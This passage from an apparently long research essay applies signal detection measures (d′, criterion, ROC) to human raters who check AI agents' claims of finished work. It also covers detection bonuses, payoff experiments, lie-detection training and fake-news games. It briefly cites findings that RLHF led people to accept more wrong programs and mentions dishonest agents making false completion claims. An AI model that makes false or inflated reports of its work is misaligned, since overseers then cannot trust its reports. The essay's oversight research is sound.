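The second and third rows match the running example before and after the bonus, so the bonus's only effect could be that raters now flag claims they are unsure about. The table also shows why a study needs a rule for "unsure" answers. Dividing the number of flags by all the claims treats "unsure" as acceptance, and dropping the "unsure" claims gives different rates.

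The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random false claim raises more doubt than a random true one. Advani used this measure, under the name AUROC, to score AI judges. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.85. The smooth curve for a d′ of 1.53 gives 0.86 because it bulges above the straight lines. For the better checkers, with a d′ of 2.12, the area is 0.93. The main advantage of AUC over d′ is that it doesn't require bell curves.

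Confidence ratings also let researchers test whether the two curves have the same width. False claims may well vary more than true ones, since they range from a refund that never happened to one wrong number in a long report, and this would make their curve wider. To check, researchers plot z(H) against z(F) for each row of a table like the one above. If the curves are normal, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope, s, is the spread of the true claims divided by the spread of the false ones, so it equals 1 when the widths are equal.

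Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured this slope for three small language models over 168,000 answers to factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its answer as its confidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. It is typically about 0.80 for people in memory experiments.

A slope of 0.80 is enough to mislead someone who uses the simple formula. Suppose the raters start at 60% hits and 10% false alarms as before, but the false claims are 1.25 times as spread out as the true ones. If the raters now lower their limit until they flag 24.4% of true claims, they catch 76.5% of false ones instead of 80%. The simple formula then gives a d′ of 1.42, down from 1.53, and the raters appear to have got worse when they have only become more suspicious. The corrected measure,

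- d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

is 1.41 both times. Cacioli prints this formula with s multiplying z(H), which would be right only if s were the inverse ratio.

Researchers should also fix the confidence categories in advance. When Cacioli divided one model's confidence into categories with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths, d_a changed by 0.45 on average, while AUC hardly changed. A change of 0.45 is most of the gap between the suspicious and the careful raters in the example.

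### Perfect scores and pooled raters

The formulas break down if a rater catches every false claim or flags no true ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer of each kind:

- H = (hits + 0.5) / (false claims + 1)
- F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (true claims + 1)

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to models' refusals of unsafe requests, and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people's judgements of whether they are dealing with an AI. Researchers should correct every rater's rates, even those that don't need it, so that scores remain comparable.

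The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but with few judgments the estimate can still depend heavily on a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people judged the results of finished agent runs using three different summaries of what the agent had done. With one summary, a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people rejected 15 of 23 wrong results and none of 12 right ones. The corrected d′ is 2.14. If one person had rejected one right result, it would have been 1.57.

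The corrected z(H) for a perfect score also depends on the number of false claims in the test. It is 2.33 for a rater who catches 50 out of 50 and 3.09 for one who catches 500 out of 500. Researchers therefore learn little about discrimination from easy test items. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations. They caught over 99% of the planted errors whether or not the assistant described its work. But as that description became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The researchers attribute this rise to a shift in the criterion, which is plausible. But with hits near 100%, these rates alone can't rule out that the model also became worse at recognising correct work.

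Pooling raters' answers creates a different distortion, in which the combined d′ can fall well below each rater's own. Suppose one rater flags 30% of false claims and 2% of true ones, and another flags 95% and 54%. Each has a d′ of about 1.5, but their pooled rates of about 63% and 28% give a d′ of only 0.90.

In a bonus experiment, this could make discrimination appear to improve when it had not. If half of the raters started out like the first of these two and half like the second, and the bonus brought them all to 80% hits and 24.4% false alarms, the pooled d′ would rise from 0.90 to 1.53. No rater would have become better at telling true claims from false ones. A bonus that affected only some raters could make discrimination appear to fall.

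Researchers can avoid this by calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias* similarly calculates d′ for each system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and averages the results, though it first pools requests of different clarity. Averaging works poorly when each rater has judged only a few claims, because the log-linear correction then has a large effect. For a rater who catches 8 of 10 false claims and flags 1 of 10 true ones, the correction lowers d′ from 2.12 to 1.84. Every rater should therefore judge the same number of claims of each kind, both with and without the bonus.

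### Measurements of people judging AI output

Published studies rarely report d′ for people who judge agents' work, but some report enough data to calculate it. Of these, a second experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is the closest to a test of how people judge completion claims. Twelve employees of a large technology firm looked at finished runs of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions, and said whether each result was correct. Each person judged four runs in the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps beside screenshots, and four in a new interface that added a checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Half of the results were wrong.

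The participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the new one. The number of errors that were misses and the number that were false alarms can be calculated from the published average confidence for each kind of answer. The table includes that result and two other studies. All d′ and c values are derived, with the log-linear correction in the first two rows. In every row, a hit means rejecting something that is wrong.

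| Study and condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary display | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2.15 | 0.98 |
| Irons and colleagues, whole article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues, three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues, model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
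| Berger and colleagues, advice that contradicted the person | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |

Comparisons are safer within a study than between studies, since some tasks are simply harder than others.

People judging agent runs accepted nearly half of the wrong results and almost all of the right ones, so they erred towards trust. Two answers account for all of the new interface's apparent large increase in d′. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report no meaningful effect on accuracy, and their confidence interval covers both a moderate loss and a large gain.

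Their confidence ratings, however, favor the ordinary display. With that display, people who accepted a wrong result were less confident (3.64 on a seven-point scale) than people who accepted a right one (5.05), so low confidence was some indication that a result was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong results and 4.71 for right ones. The AUC, calculated roughly from the published means and spreads, is about 0.85 for the ordinary display and 0.76 for the new interface. Twelve people are too few to settle which display is better, but yes-or-no verdicts alone would not have shown that the two measures disagree.

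The figures from Irons and colleagues support the earlier reading of their experiment. Discrimination was nearly the same in the three groups, while c ranged from 0.07 to 1.15. The d′ for the group with explanations is the least certain because it depends on a very small false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% instead of 2%, d′ would be 1.5. All three d′ values come from group averages, so they probably understate how well a typical participant could discriminate.

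Only Berger and colleagues' result has a negative c. Their participants had answered before the AI disagreed with them, and they mostly kept their first answer. The d′ of 0.43 measures how well they distinguished good advice from bad in those disputed cases, which are presumably harder than average.

An older result can't be converted in the same way. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that people accepted more wrong programs after RLHF, so the hit rate (the share of wrong programs they rejected) fell from about 70% to 52%. We can't tell whether this was a loss of discrimination, a rise in trust or both without the share of right programs that people rejected before and after RLHF.

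### What a change in c or d′ leaves open

Response bias, measured by c, changes when raters decide to flag claims more or less readily, but it also changes if the claims themselves start to look different. Witt and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Ten simulated observers classified lines of 5 and 7 cm as short or long, always using a limit of 6 cm. The tails changed how long every line appeared, which changed c but not d′. When the researchers instead moved the limit and left the perceived lengths alone, they got similar values.

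A rater's c can change even if their standard of proof doesn't, because c measures the limit relative to the two curves, and something may shift both curves by the same amount. If only one curve shifts, d′ changes too. For example, news reports about dishonest agents might make every completion claim look more doubtful. A rater who read them could flag more true and false claims without changing their standard of proof, and c would fall just as it would if a bonus led the rater to flag claims on weaker evidence. Similarly, the explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues may have made both right and wrong answers seem better supported, instead of making people less demanding.

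Asking raters for their reasons can help identify the cause of false alarms. Chen and colleagues' models often saw reviews without the names of the restaurants they described. In about 60% of the false alarms under that condition, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant the evidence was about. Adding the names eliminated that reason and greatly reduced the false alarms, though some models still rejected correct recommendations more often when the assistant's account was more detailed. A fault in how the evidence was displayed caused much of the apparent excess suspicion, so changing the incentives would have been the wrong remedy.

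The conclusion that d′ has not changed also depends on the assumption of bell curves, which may not fit raters who check records. A rater who opens an airline's database may find clear proof that no refund went out, or may find nothing useful. Suppose raters find such proof for 55.6% of false claims and for no true ones, and that they flag every claim they disprove and 10% of the rest. Their hit rate is then 60% and their false-alarm rate 10%, the same as in the running example before the bonus.

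If the bonus only made these raters flag more of the claims they had no proof against, 24.4% instead of 10%, their hit rate would rise to 66%. To reach 80% with the same false alarm rate, they would have to find proof against about 74% of false claims. Under this model, the change that the standard formulas attribute entirely to suspicion would include a substantial improvement in checking.

Confidence ratings can help decide between the two models. Raters who rely on proof should call many false claims "certainly false" but almost no true ones. Their ROC should be a straight line from 56% hits at zero false alarms to 100% hits at 100% false alarms, instead of curving up from zero. Researchers who have only yes-or-no verdicts should publish each rater's four raw counts so that others can recalculate the result under a different model.

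## How a bonus for catching false claims changes a rater's best strategy

The raters in the running example caught more false claims after the bonus because they flagged claims on weaker evidence. They were not necessarily being careless, since flagging more claims can be the best response to the bonus for a rater who wants to earn as much as possible and has no more evidence to check.

### The rule that earns the most

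Let q be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that a claim is false given everything the rater has seen. Each verdict has an expected payment:

- flagging earns q × (value of a hit) − (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm)
- accepting earns (1 − q) × (value of accepting a true claim) − q × (cost of a miss)

A "value" is what the developer pays for a correct verdict, and a "cost" is what the developer deducts for a wrong one. Flagging earns more when

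q / (1 − q) > (value of accepting a true claim + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The bottom sum, the stake on false claims, is the difference in pay between judging a false claim correctly and judging it wrongly. The top sum is the stake on true claims. Pay affects the best strategy only through these sums, so paying 10 cents more for a hit has the same effect as deducting 10 cents more for a miss.

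The rater's suspicion depends on how common false claims are and on what the evidence in this case suggests. By Bayes' theorem, q / (1 − q) equals base rate / (1 − base rate) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this evidence is among false claims than among true ones. The rater should therefore flag a claim when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [stake on true claims / stake on false claims]

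*Adaptive Criterion Setting in Perceptual Decision Making* (Stüttgen, Yildiz and Güntürkün, 2011) gives the same rule for pigeons working for grain. The right-hand side of the rule is the best value of β, and when the bell curves are equally wide, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′.

It is often easier to think of the rule as a minimum level of suspicion:

flag when q > stake on true claims / (stake on true claims + stake on false claims)

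This version omits the base rate because q already reflects it. If the stakes are equal, the rater should flag any claim that is more likely false than true.

### A 29-cent bonus in the running example

Suppose that 20% of claims are false, and that a developer pays raters 11 cents for accepting a true claim, 20 cents for flagging a false one and nothing for a wrong verdict. A rater should flag a claim when they judge the probability that it is false to be above 11/31, or about 35%. This threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 × 11/20 = 2.2. With a d′ of 1.53, the rule produces 60% hits and 10% false alarms, which are the example's rates before the bonus.

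The developer now adds a detection bonus of 29 cents. A caught false claim pays 49 cents, about two and a half times as much as before, so the minimum suspicion for flagging a claim falls to 11/60, or about 18%, and the minimum likelihood ratio falls to 0.9. The rater's hit rate is now 80% and the false alarm rate is 24%. The rater's d′ is still 1.53 because the bonus adds no information about any claim, but the rater now flags some claims that they consider 80% likely to be true.

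The effect of a given bonus depends heavily on how common the rater believes false claims are. The table gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for a rater with a d′ of 1.53.

| Share of claims that are false | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% hits, 1% false alarms | 43% hits, 4% false alarms |
| 20% | 60% hits, 10% false alarms | 80% hits, 24% false alarms |
| 50% | 88% hits, 35% false alarms | 96% hits, 58% false alarms |

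With this bonus, a rater who knows that half the claims in a test are false should flag most of the true claims as false. A developer who tested the bonus on such a set would see far more false alarms than the bonus would cause in ordinary work.

The bonus encourages raters to flag more claims, which may be what the developer needs. If the developer paid equally for every correct verdict and 20% of claims were false, a rater's best strategy would catch only about 45% of the false ones. If accepting a false claim does about four and a half times as much harm as flagging a true one, raters who can discriminate only this well can't improve on the rates under the bonus.

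### Paying for flags that nobody checks

The calculation above assumes the developer knows which flags are correct. On ordinary work the developer usually doesn't, and may be tempted to pay for every flag.

A false alarm then earns 49 cents instead of nothing. In the formula, its cost is −49 cents, and the stake on true claims becomes 11 − 49 = −38 cents. The minimum suspicion is now below zero, so the rater earns the most by flagging every claim, even those that are certainly true, and has no financial reason to read the reports. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both go to 100%, so the verdicts don't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

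Occasional checks do not solve this if the only penalty for a false alarm is losing the payment for that flag. Suppose the developer checks a random share of flags and withholds the 49 cents if the claim turns out to be true. A rater who is certain a claim is true earns 11 cents by accepting it. Flagging it earns 49 cents unless the flag is checked, so accepting pays better on average only if the developer checks more than about 78% of flags.

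### What people do when the pay is unequal

In many psychology experiments, participants earn more for one kind of correct answer than for another, or lose more for one kind of error. The tasks are usually simple judgements of memory or perception.

In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020) showed 39 people photographs of faces and then asked them which faces in a larger set they had seen before. Each person did this in ten sessions over six weeks. A correct answer always earned 5 cents. In some blocks, calling a new face old (a false alarm) cost 10 cents and calling an old face new (a miss) cost nothing. In other blocks, the penalties were reversed. The average criterion, c, was about +1.0 when false alarms cost money and −1.0 when misses did. Most of the adjustment came quickly. The gap in c between the two conditions was 1.5 in the first session and 2.1 in the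 second.

People differed greatly in how far they moved their limit, and these differences lasted. Some hardly moved it even in the tenth session, while others moved it a long way every time. The median correlation between shifts in consecutive sessions was 0.75. Raters may differ just as much in how they respond to a detection bonus.

Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion*, found a much smaller shift. Their 71 students studied word lists and then judged whether test words were old or new. In one condition, students gained 15 cents for recognizing an old word and lost 15 for missing one, but gained or lost only 5 cents on new words. The other condition reversed the amounts. The average c moved only from −0.09 to 0.19, and d′ was nearly the same, at 1.10 and 1.15.

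The shift was small even in Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni's *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions* (2017), where people received feedback after every answer. 58 students each made 288 decisions about which of two circles contained more dots. A correct answer always paid more for one circle than for the other, and the amounts changed from trial to trial. A β of 1 would have meant ignoring the difference in pay, and the best β was one third. The students' average β was 0.95 when they saw the payments before the dots and 0.86 when they saw them afterwards.

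In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) showed students computer-generated human figures so alike that the students had almost no evidence to judge by (d′ was only about 0.15). In the paid condition, correct answers earned 10 cents, one kind of error cost 20 cents and the other cost nothing. Students could have avoided the costly error by giving the same answer every time, but they still made it on about 30% of the trials where it was possible without feedback, and on about 20% with feedback.

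The table compares the average criterion in these experiments with the best one. The best values are approximate because they are calculated from each experiment's payments and average d′. Garcia and colleagues' average values of c are also approximate because they are converted from the average β.

| Experiment | d′ | Best c | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layher and colleagues, faces studied five times | 0.87 | −1.3 and +1.3 | −0.98 and +1.00 |
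| Layher and colleagues, faces studied once | 0.41 | −2.7 and +2.7 | −1.00 and +1.03 |
| Frithsen and colleagues | 1.10 and 1.15 | −1.0 and +1.0 | −0.09 and +0.19 |
| Garcia and colleagues, payments shown last | 0.95 | −1.2 | −0.16 |
| Garcia and colleagues, payments shown first | 1.02 | −1.1 | −0.05 |
| Kantner and colleagues, no feedback | about 0.15 | about −7 and +7 | about −0.55 and +0.43 |

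In every row, people moved their limit in the profitable direction but stopped short of the best value. The evidence from these four experiments is somewhat narrow, because Michael Miller is an author of three of them and the participants were mostly students. It does agree with an earlier finding that Garcia and colleagues describe as robust.

A real detection bonus would therefore probably change raters' behavior less than the formula predicts. If the raters in the running example moved halfway to their new limit, measured in the logarithm of β, they would catch about 71% of false claims and flag about 16% of true ones.

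### What pigeons do

Researchers have also studied this effect in animals, whose rewards they can change repeatedly over many weeks. Stüttgen and colleagues trained six pigeons to peck one key for dark shades of grey and another for light shades. Correct pecks on one key then brought food 60% of the time, and correct pecks on the other only 30% or 20%. After about 15 daily sessions, the researchers switched which key brought food more often.

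At first, the birds favored the answer with the larger reward too strongly. Over the following sessions, most of them shifted back to a criterion close to the optimal one. A model in which only the criterion changed from session to session, while the distributions of evidence stayed fixed, accounted for most of the variation in their choices. When the difference in reward was largest, one bird pecked only the key with the larger reward, much like a rater who flags every claim.

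The birds gained almost nothing by adjusting their limits. A bird that never moved its limit would have lost at most 3% of the available food, and the birds often lost more than that by overshooting at first. Stüttgen and colleagues conclude that the pigeons probably weren't tracking their total earnings. They calculate that detecting a 5% fall in the total would take more than 5,000 trials, while detecting that the reward for one answer had halved would take only about 30. Raters might respond similarly, because each bonus is easy to notice and the payments they lose through false alarms are spread thinly over many claims.

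### Why people stop short of the best limit

Part of the explanation is that moving the limit further often earns a rater little. Over 1,000 claims in the running example, a rater who ignored the new bonus and kept the old limit would earn $138, while one who adopted the best limit would earn about $145. That 5% difference is a weak reason to change how one works, and a rater could easily fail to notice it.

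If this were the main reason, people should come closer to the best limit when the two kinds of item are easier to tell apart, because earnings then usually depend more on where the limit is. They do in some experiments where people sort dots by position. But Layher and colleagues' participants used the same limits for faces they had seen once and faces they had seen five times, although the best limits were about twice as extreme for the faces seen once. Small rewards also can't explain Frithsen and colleagues' result, because their students earned an average of $12.86 from the unequal payments and could have earned about $17 with the best limits.

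People also seem to care about being right. In the running example, the bonus lets a rater earn more by letting accuracy fall from 84% to about 76%, and a conscientious rater may resist that. Results from Frithsen and colleagues fit this explanation. When they changed the share of old words between 70% and 30%, c moved by 0.48, compared with 0.29 when they changed the pay. Adjusting to the base rate raises accuracy, whereas adjusting to unequal pay lowers it. Layher and colleagues found a larger shift for pay than for base rates, but their base-rate group received a flat $10 whatever they answered, so the two groups had different reasons to try.

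Kantner and colleagues propose a related reason, that people are reluctant to set aside even a nearly worthless impression of an item. To test this, they told some participants that a fault had prevented them from seeing the study pictures at all. These participants had no memories to consult, yet they made only modestly fewer of the costly errors. Kantner and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which people studied rows of dashes instead of words and still didn't move their limits far enough. A rater who has read an agent's report may likewise hesitate to flag a claim that looks true, whatever the bonus.

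The effect of a bonus also depends on how much attention raters pay to it. Garcia and colleagues' participants moved closer to the best limit when they saw the payments immediately before answering. They also moved further when the gap between the payments was wide (21 points against 1) than when it was narrow (12 points against 10), even though the best limit was the same in both cases. However, the penalties for errors also differed. A notice of the bonus beside the flag button would probably increase its effect on suspicion, but it might also distract raters from the work they are judging. Discrimination in the dots experiment was slightly lower when the payments appeared just before the answer (0.95 against 1.02), although a difference of that size could easily be chance.

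### Whether pay changes discrimination

The rule at the start of this section treats d′ as fixed. Most of the experiments above support this assumption, because the payments moved c but barely changed d′. McCarthy and Davison (1982), in *Independence of stimulus discriminability from absolute rate of reinforcement*, similarly found that two pigeons distinguishing lights of different durations did not discriminate better when rewards were more frequent overall.

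Krol and El-Deredy (2012), in *Payoff Changes Sensitivity by Modulating the Processing Style*, found an exception. They superimposed two photographs and asked people whether the target photograph dominated. People discriminated significantly better when the payments favoured "yes" than when the payments were neutral or favoured "no". Krol and El-Deredy suggest that a reward for "yes" encourages people to look for the target, which makes the rest of the picture easier to ignore.

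Something similar could happen with raters. A detection bonus gives a rater a reason to look for signs of failure, and one clear sign, such as a missing refund, is enough to show that a claim is false. A rater who looks for signs of success may stop at the first passing test. But the effect doesn't appear to be general. When Frithsen and colleagues combined their pay and base-rate conditions, discrimination was slightly worse where "old" was the favoured answer (1.06 against 1.14).

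Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested whether people judge better when more money depends on their answers. They asked 321 people to judge whether each of 120 factual statements was true. One statement was that the first windmills were built in Persia. Half of the statements were false. Participants had seen half of all the statements earlier in the session, and seeing a statement before tends to make it seem truer. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, a second group gained or lost 5 cents, and a third received no bonus.

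The paid groups took longer, at 4.2 and 4.3 seconds per statement compared with 3.8 seconds for the unpaid group. The groups answered 52.1%, 51.3% and 52.5% of the statements correctly, and neither d′ nor β differed significantly between them. The payments treated both kinds of answer alike, so there was no reason to expect β to move as it would under a detection bonus. The experiment does show that payment can increase effort without improving discrimination. Participants had been told to turn off their phones, so extra effort was unlikely to help them judge statements about facts they had never learned.

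### When extra effort finds extra evidence

A rater's judgement is evidence-limited if the rater has already learned all they can from the available evidence, and effort-limited if more work, such as opening a log or rerunning a test, would uncover something new. A bonus can raise discrimination only in the effort-limited case.

If two pieces of evidence are independent, the d′ for both together is the square root of the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1.53 from the agent's report alone and would have the same d′ from the log alone. Using both gives a d′ of about 2.17, slightly above the 2.12 of the careful checkers in the running example. Reading the same report twice adds little, because the rater repeats most of the errors from the first reading.

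A rater will make a conclusive check only if it seems worth the time. Without checking, a rater who accepts a claim has probability q of losing the stake on false claims, and a rater who flags it has probability 1 − q of losing the stake on true claims. A sensible rater chooses the option with the smaller expected loss, and the value of a conclusive check equals that loss. The table shows this value for the payments in the running example.

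| Suspicion before checking | Value of a check without the bonus | Value of a check with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 10% | 2.0 cents | 4.9 cents |
| 25% | 5.0 cents | 8.3 cents |
| 50% | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 80% | 2.2 cents | 2.2 cents |

The bonus makes checking more valuable for claims that the rater would otherwise accept. It adds nothing to the value of checking claims at 50% or 80%, because the rater would flag them anyway and collect any bonus due. A check is never worth more than the 11 cents at stake on a true claim, however large the bonus is.

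Whether these small sums justify a check depends on what else the rater could earn in that time. If a rater can earn $15 an hour by moving on to the next claim, a one-minute check costs 25 cents and is never worthwhile at these rates. A 20-second check costs about 8.3 cents, which is worthwhile only with the bonus, and only for claims that are between about 17% and 24% likely to be false. The bonus does lead to some checking in this case, but lowering the limit takes the rater no time.

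Some raters may check carefully for reasons other than money, and others may be unable to benefit from checking. A person who can't read code will learn little from a log, however large the bonus. Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged many programs even though they had a financial incentive to be right. But Rosset and colleagues' annotators missed problems that the verifier found in runs they had already seen, so more careful work might have prevented at least some of their errors.

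Participants in the payoff experiments, who had to remember a face or judge dots that disappeared after 0.7 seconds, could not find more evidence. Their steady d′ is therefore a reasonable guide to how a bonus would affect raters who see only an agent's closing message. Raters who can open the airline's database and look for the refund might respond to a bonus by looking more often as well as by flagging more of the claims they haven't checked, so the experiments are a poor guide to how they would behave.

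## What lie-detection and fake-news studies show about making people more suspicious

Police forces train investigators to spot lies, and researchers have built games and short courses to help people recognise fake news and AI-generated images. Like a detection bonus, these programmes aim to get people to catch more falsehoods, but most use teaching rather than payment. Several research groups have measured whether the people they taught became better at telling true from false or just more likely to say "false".

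### How well untrained people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combines results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged whether someone was lying, without training or special aids. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and were right 54% of the time on average. With lies as the signal, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 39%, so

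- d′ = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20
- c = −(−0.08 − 0.28) / 2 = 0.18

People lean slightly towards belief and can hardly tell lies from truths. The meta-analysis also gives a "d" of about 0.40, a different measure that compares people's average accuracy with how much accuracy varies from person to person.

People are so poor at telling lies from truths that they can catch more lies only by disbelieving many truths. If they became suspicious enough to catch 80% of lies, they would also call about 74% of truths lies. The raters in the running example would reject 24% of true claims if they caught 80% of false ones.

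### Training and experience in police work

*He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) reviewed earlier studies of training and experience in lie detection and reported a new experiment, in which 49 law enforcement investigators watched taped interviews with suspects and said whether each suspect was lying. In both, people with training or experience were no better than others at telling lies from truth, but they were more likely to answer "deceit". Meissner and Kassin call this "investigator bias". The investigators chose their careers, so part of the difference may be that suspicious people join the police.

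Their next experiment tested whether investigators are biased towards seeing lies or towards seeing guilt. Either bias would lead them to disbelieve a denial, but only a bias towards seeing lies would lead them to disbelieve a confession. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. They then played ten of these confessions, five of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students.

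Investigators believed 67% of the false confessions, compared with 46% for the students, while both groups believed about the same share of the true ones. The investigators expected guilt and accepted whatever pointed to it, whereas a general suspicion of lying should have made them reject more confessions than the students did. A rater who expects agents to fail might similarly doubt their claims of success but believe a mistaken report of failure. This extrapolates from police to raters, and testing it would require a test set that includes reports of failure as well as completion claims.

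Kassin and colleagues thought the investigators might have done badly because false confessions were much more common in the experiment than in police work. So they told 20 new investigators and 21 new students that half of the confessions were false. The table compares them with the people who watched the same videotape without being told this. A false confession is the signal in the table, although the researchers counted a true confession judged true as a hit. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

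| Group watching the videotape | False confessions rejected | True confessions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, no information | 26% | 42% | −0.43 | 0.42 |
| Investigators, told that half were false | 47% | 50% | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Students, no information | 50% | 44% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Students, told that half were false | 54% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

One sentence of instruction removed almost all of the investigators' bias. Investigators who received it were 48.5% accurate, compared with 42.1% for those who did not, and neither figure differed significantly from guessing. The instructed investigators also remained more confident than the students. The negative d′ in the first row may mean little, because everyone judged the same ten confessions and one or two convincing liars could have produced it.

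By contrast, removing the picture improved discrimination but barely changed bias. In the first experiment, people who only heard the confessions were right 59.3% of the time, compared with 47.8% for people who also saw the inmates. The derived d′ was 0.49 for sound alone and −0.13 for video, and c was 0.28 and 0.24. Advani's AI judges also did slightly better when they could not see the agent's closing message. In both cases, the extra material seems to have distracted the judges more than it informed them.

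Kassin and colleagues blame poor discrimination partly on useless cues that some police training teaches, such as a suspect looking away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a series of four meta-analyses, disputes that explanation. People tend to suspect speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent, but eye contact has little effect on whom they suspect, despite what they say. The cues that influence people are largely the ones that accompany lying. The main problem is that liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly that even good cues help little.

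Trainers can limit the bias that their courses produce. In *From the Field*, Blair (2006) randomly assigned 92 criminal justice students to a normal course in detecting deception or to the same course with added information about response bias. The added information reduced or reversed the shift towards seeing lies that such courses usually cause. Such information might be less effective against a detection bonus, which gives raters a lasting financial reason to flag claims.

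### What a gain on lies alone means

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer, Meissner and colleagues, 2016) reports more favourable results for training. Across 30 studies with control groups, trained people were more accurate than untrained people by 0.33 standard deviations. When lies and truths were analysed separately, with 11 studies for each, the gain was 0.42 standard deviations for lies and only 0.06 for truths.

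Suspicion alone doesn't explain this lopsided result, because it would also have made people worse at recognising truths. Suppose that people start at the untrained baseline, and that individual scores on lies and on truths each have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This spread is invented, but it lets us convert the gain of 0.42 on lies into percentage points. The table shows what that gain would look like under each explanation.

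| | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 61% | 0.20 |
| After: the gains Hauch and colleagues report | about 53% | about 62% | 0.39 |
| After: more suspicion only | about 53% | about 55% | 0.20 |

If training had only made people more suspicious, its effect on truths would have been about −0.4. The reported effect was 0.06, which suggests that training improved discrimination on average, though the d′ of 0.39 in this example is still very low.

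The averages do not show that every course worked this way, because they could include both courses that only made people more suspicious and courses that made them better at recognising both lies and truths. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to calculate d′ and c for each study before combining the results.

Training based on what speakers say had larger effects than training based on how they look or sound, and feedback had only a small effect. When trainers taught people cues to truth instead of deception, only accuracy on truths improved. People seem to get better mainly at finding what they are looking for. Training for raters could therefore cover evidence of success, such as a refund that appears in the database, as well as signs of failure.

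### The dispute over fake-news games

In the online game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake-news business and gains followers by impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and using other manipulative techniques. The game is based on inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of misinformation helps people resist it later. In early studies, people rated headlines before and after playing, and they rated the fake ones as less reliable afterwards.

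Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, objected that players might just have become more doubtful of all news. They used ROC curves to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players answered "false" more often after the games but were no better at telling true news from fake. The paper calls this "more conservative" responding because it treats true news as the signal. For raters, the signal is a false claim, so the same change would be described as a lower threshold for flagging.

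The original experiments often gave little information about false alarms. Basol and colleagues (2020), for instance, showed people 18 false tweets and 3 true ones but did not report the results for the true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of undergraduates repeated that study with 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Among the 353 participants, those who played *Bad News* lost almost as much belief in the true tweets (0.51 standard deviations) as in the false ones (0.58).

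The area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between people who played *Bad News* and a control group who played Tetris. In a Bayesian test, the data were about eight times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The Tetris players also became slightly more doubtful when they rated the tweets again, so some of the increase in suspicion in studies without a control group may come from repeating the test.

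It is less clear why the players became more doubtful. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* considers whether they demanded stronger evidence, whether the tweets seemed less true to them, or whether they merely used the rating scale differently. As in the Müller-Lyer simulation described earlier, c alone can't distinguish a change in the limit from a change in how true the tweets seemed.

Two early studies found better discrimination, but both had problems. In their 2019 study, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who developed the game, invented the false headlines but took the true ones from widely reported news, which players already rated close to the maximum. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in India in 2023, but everyone saw one fixed set of headlines before the game and another fixed set after it, so the second set may just have been easier.

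In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the Indian study with 150 people and varied which headlines came first. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. Their sample was large enough to detect an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.45 in the original study, but it could have missed a very small one.

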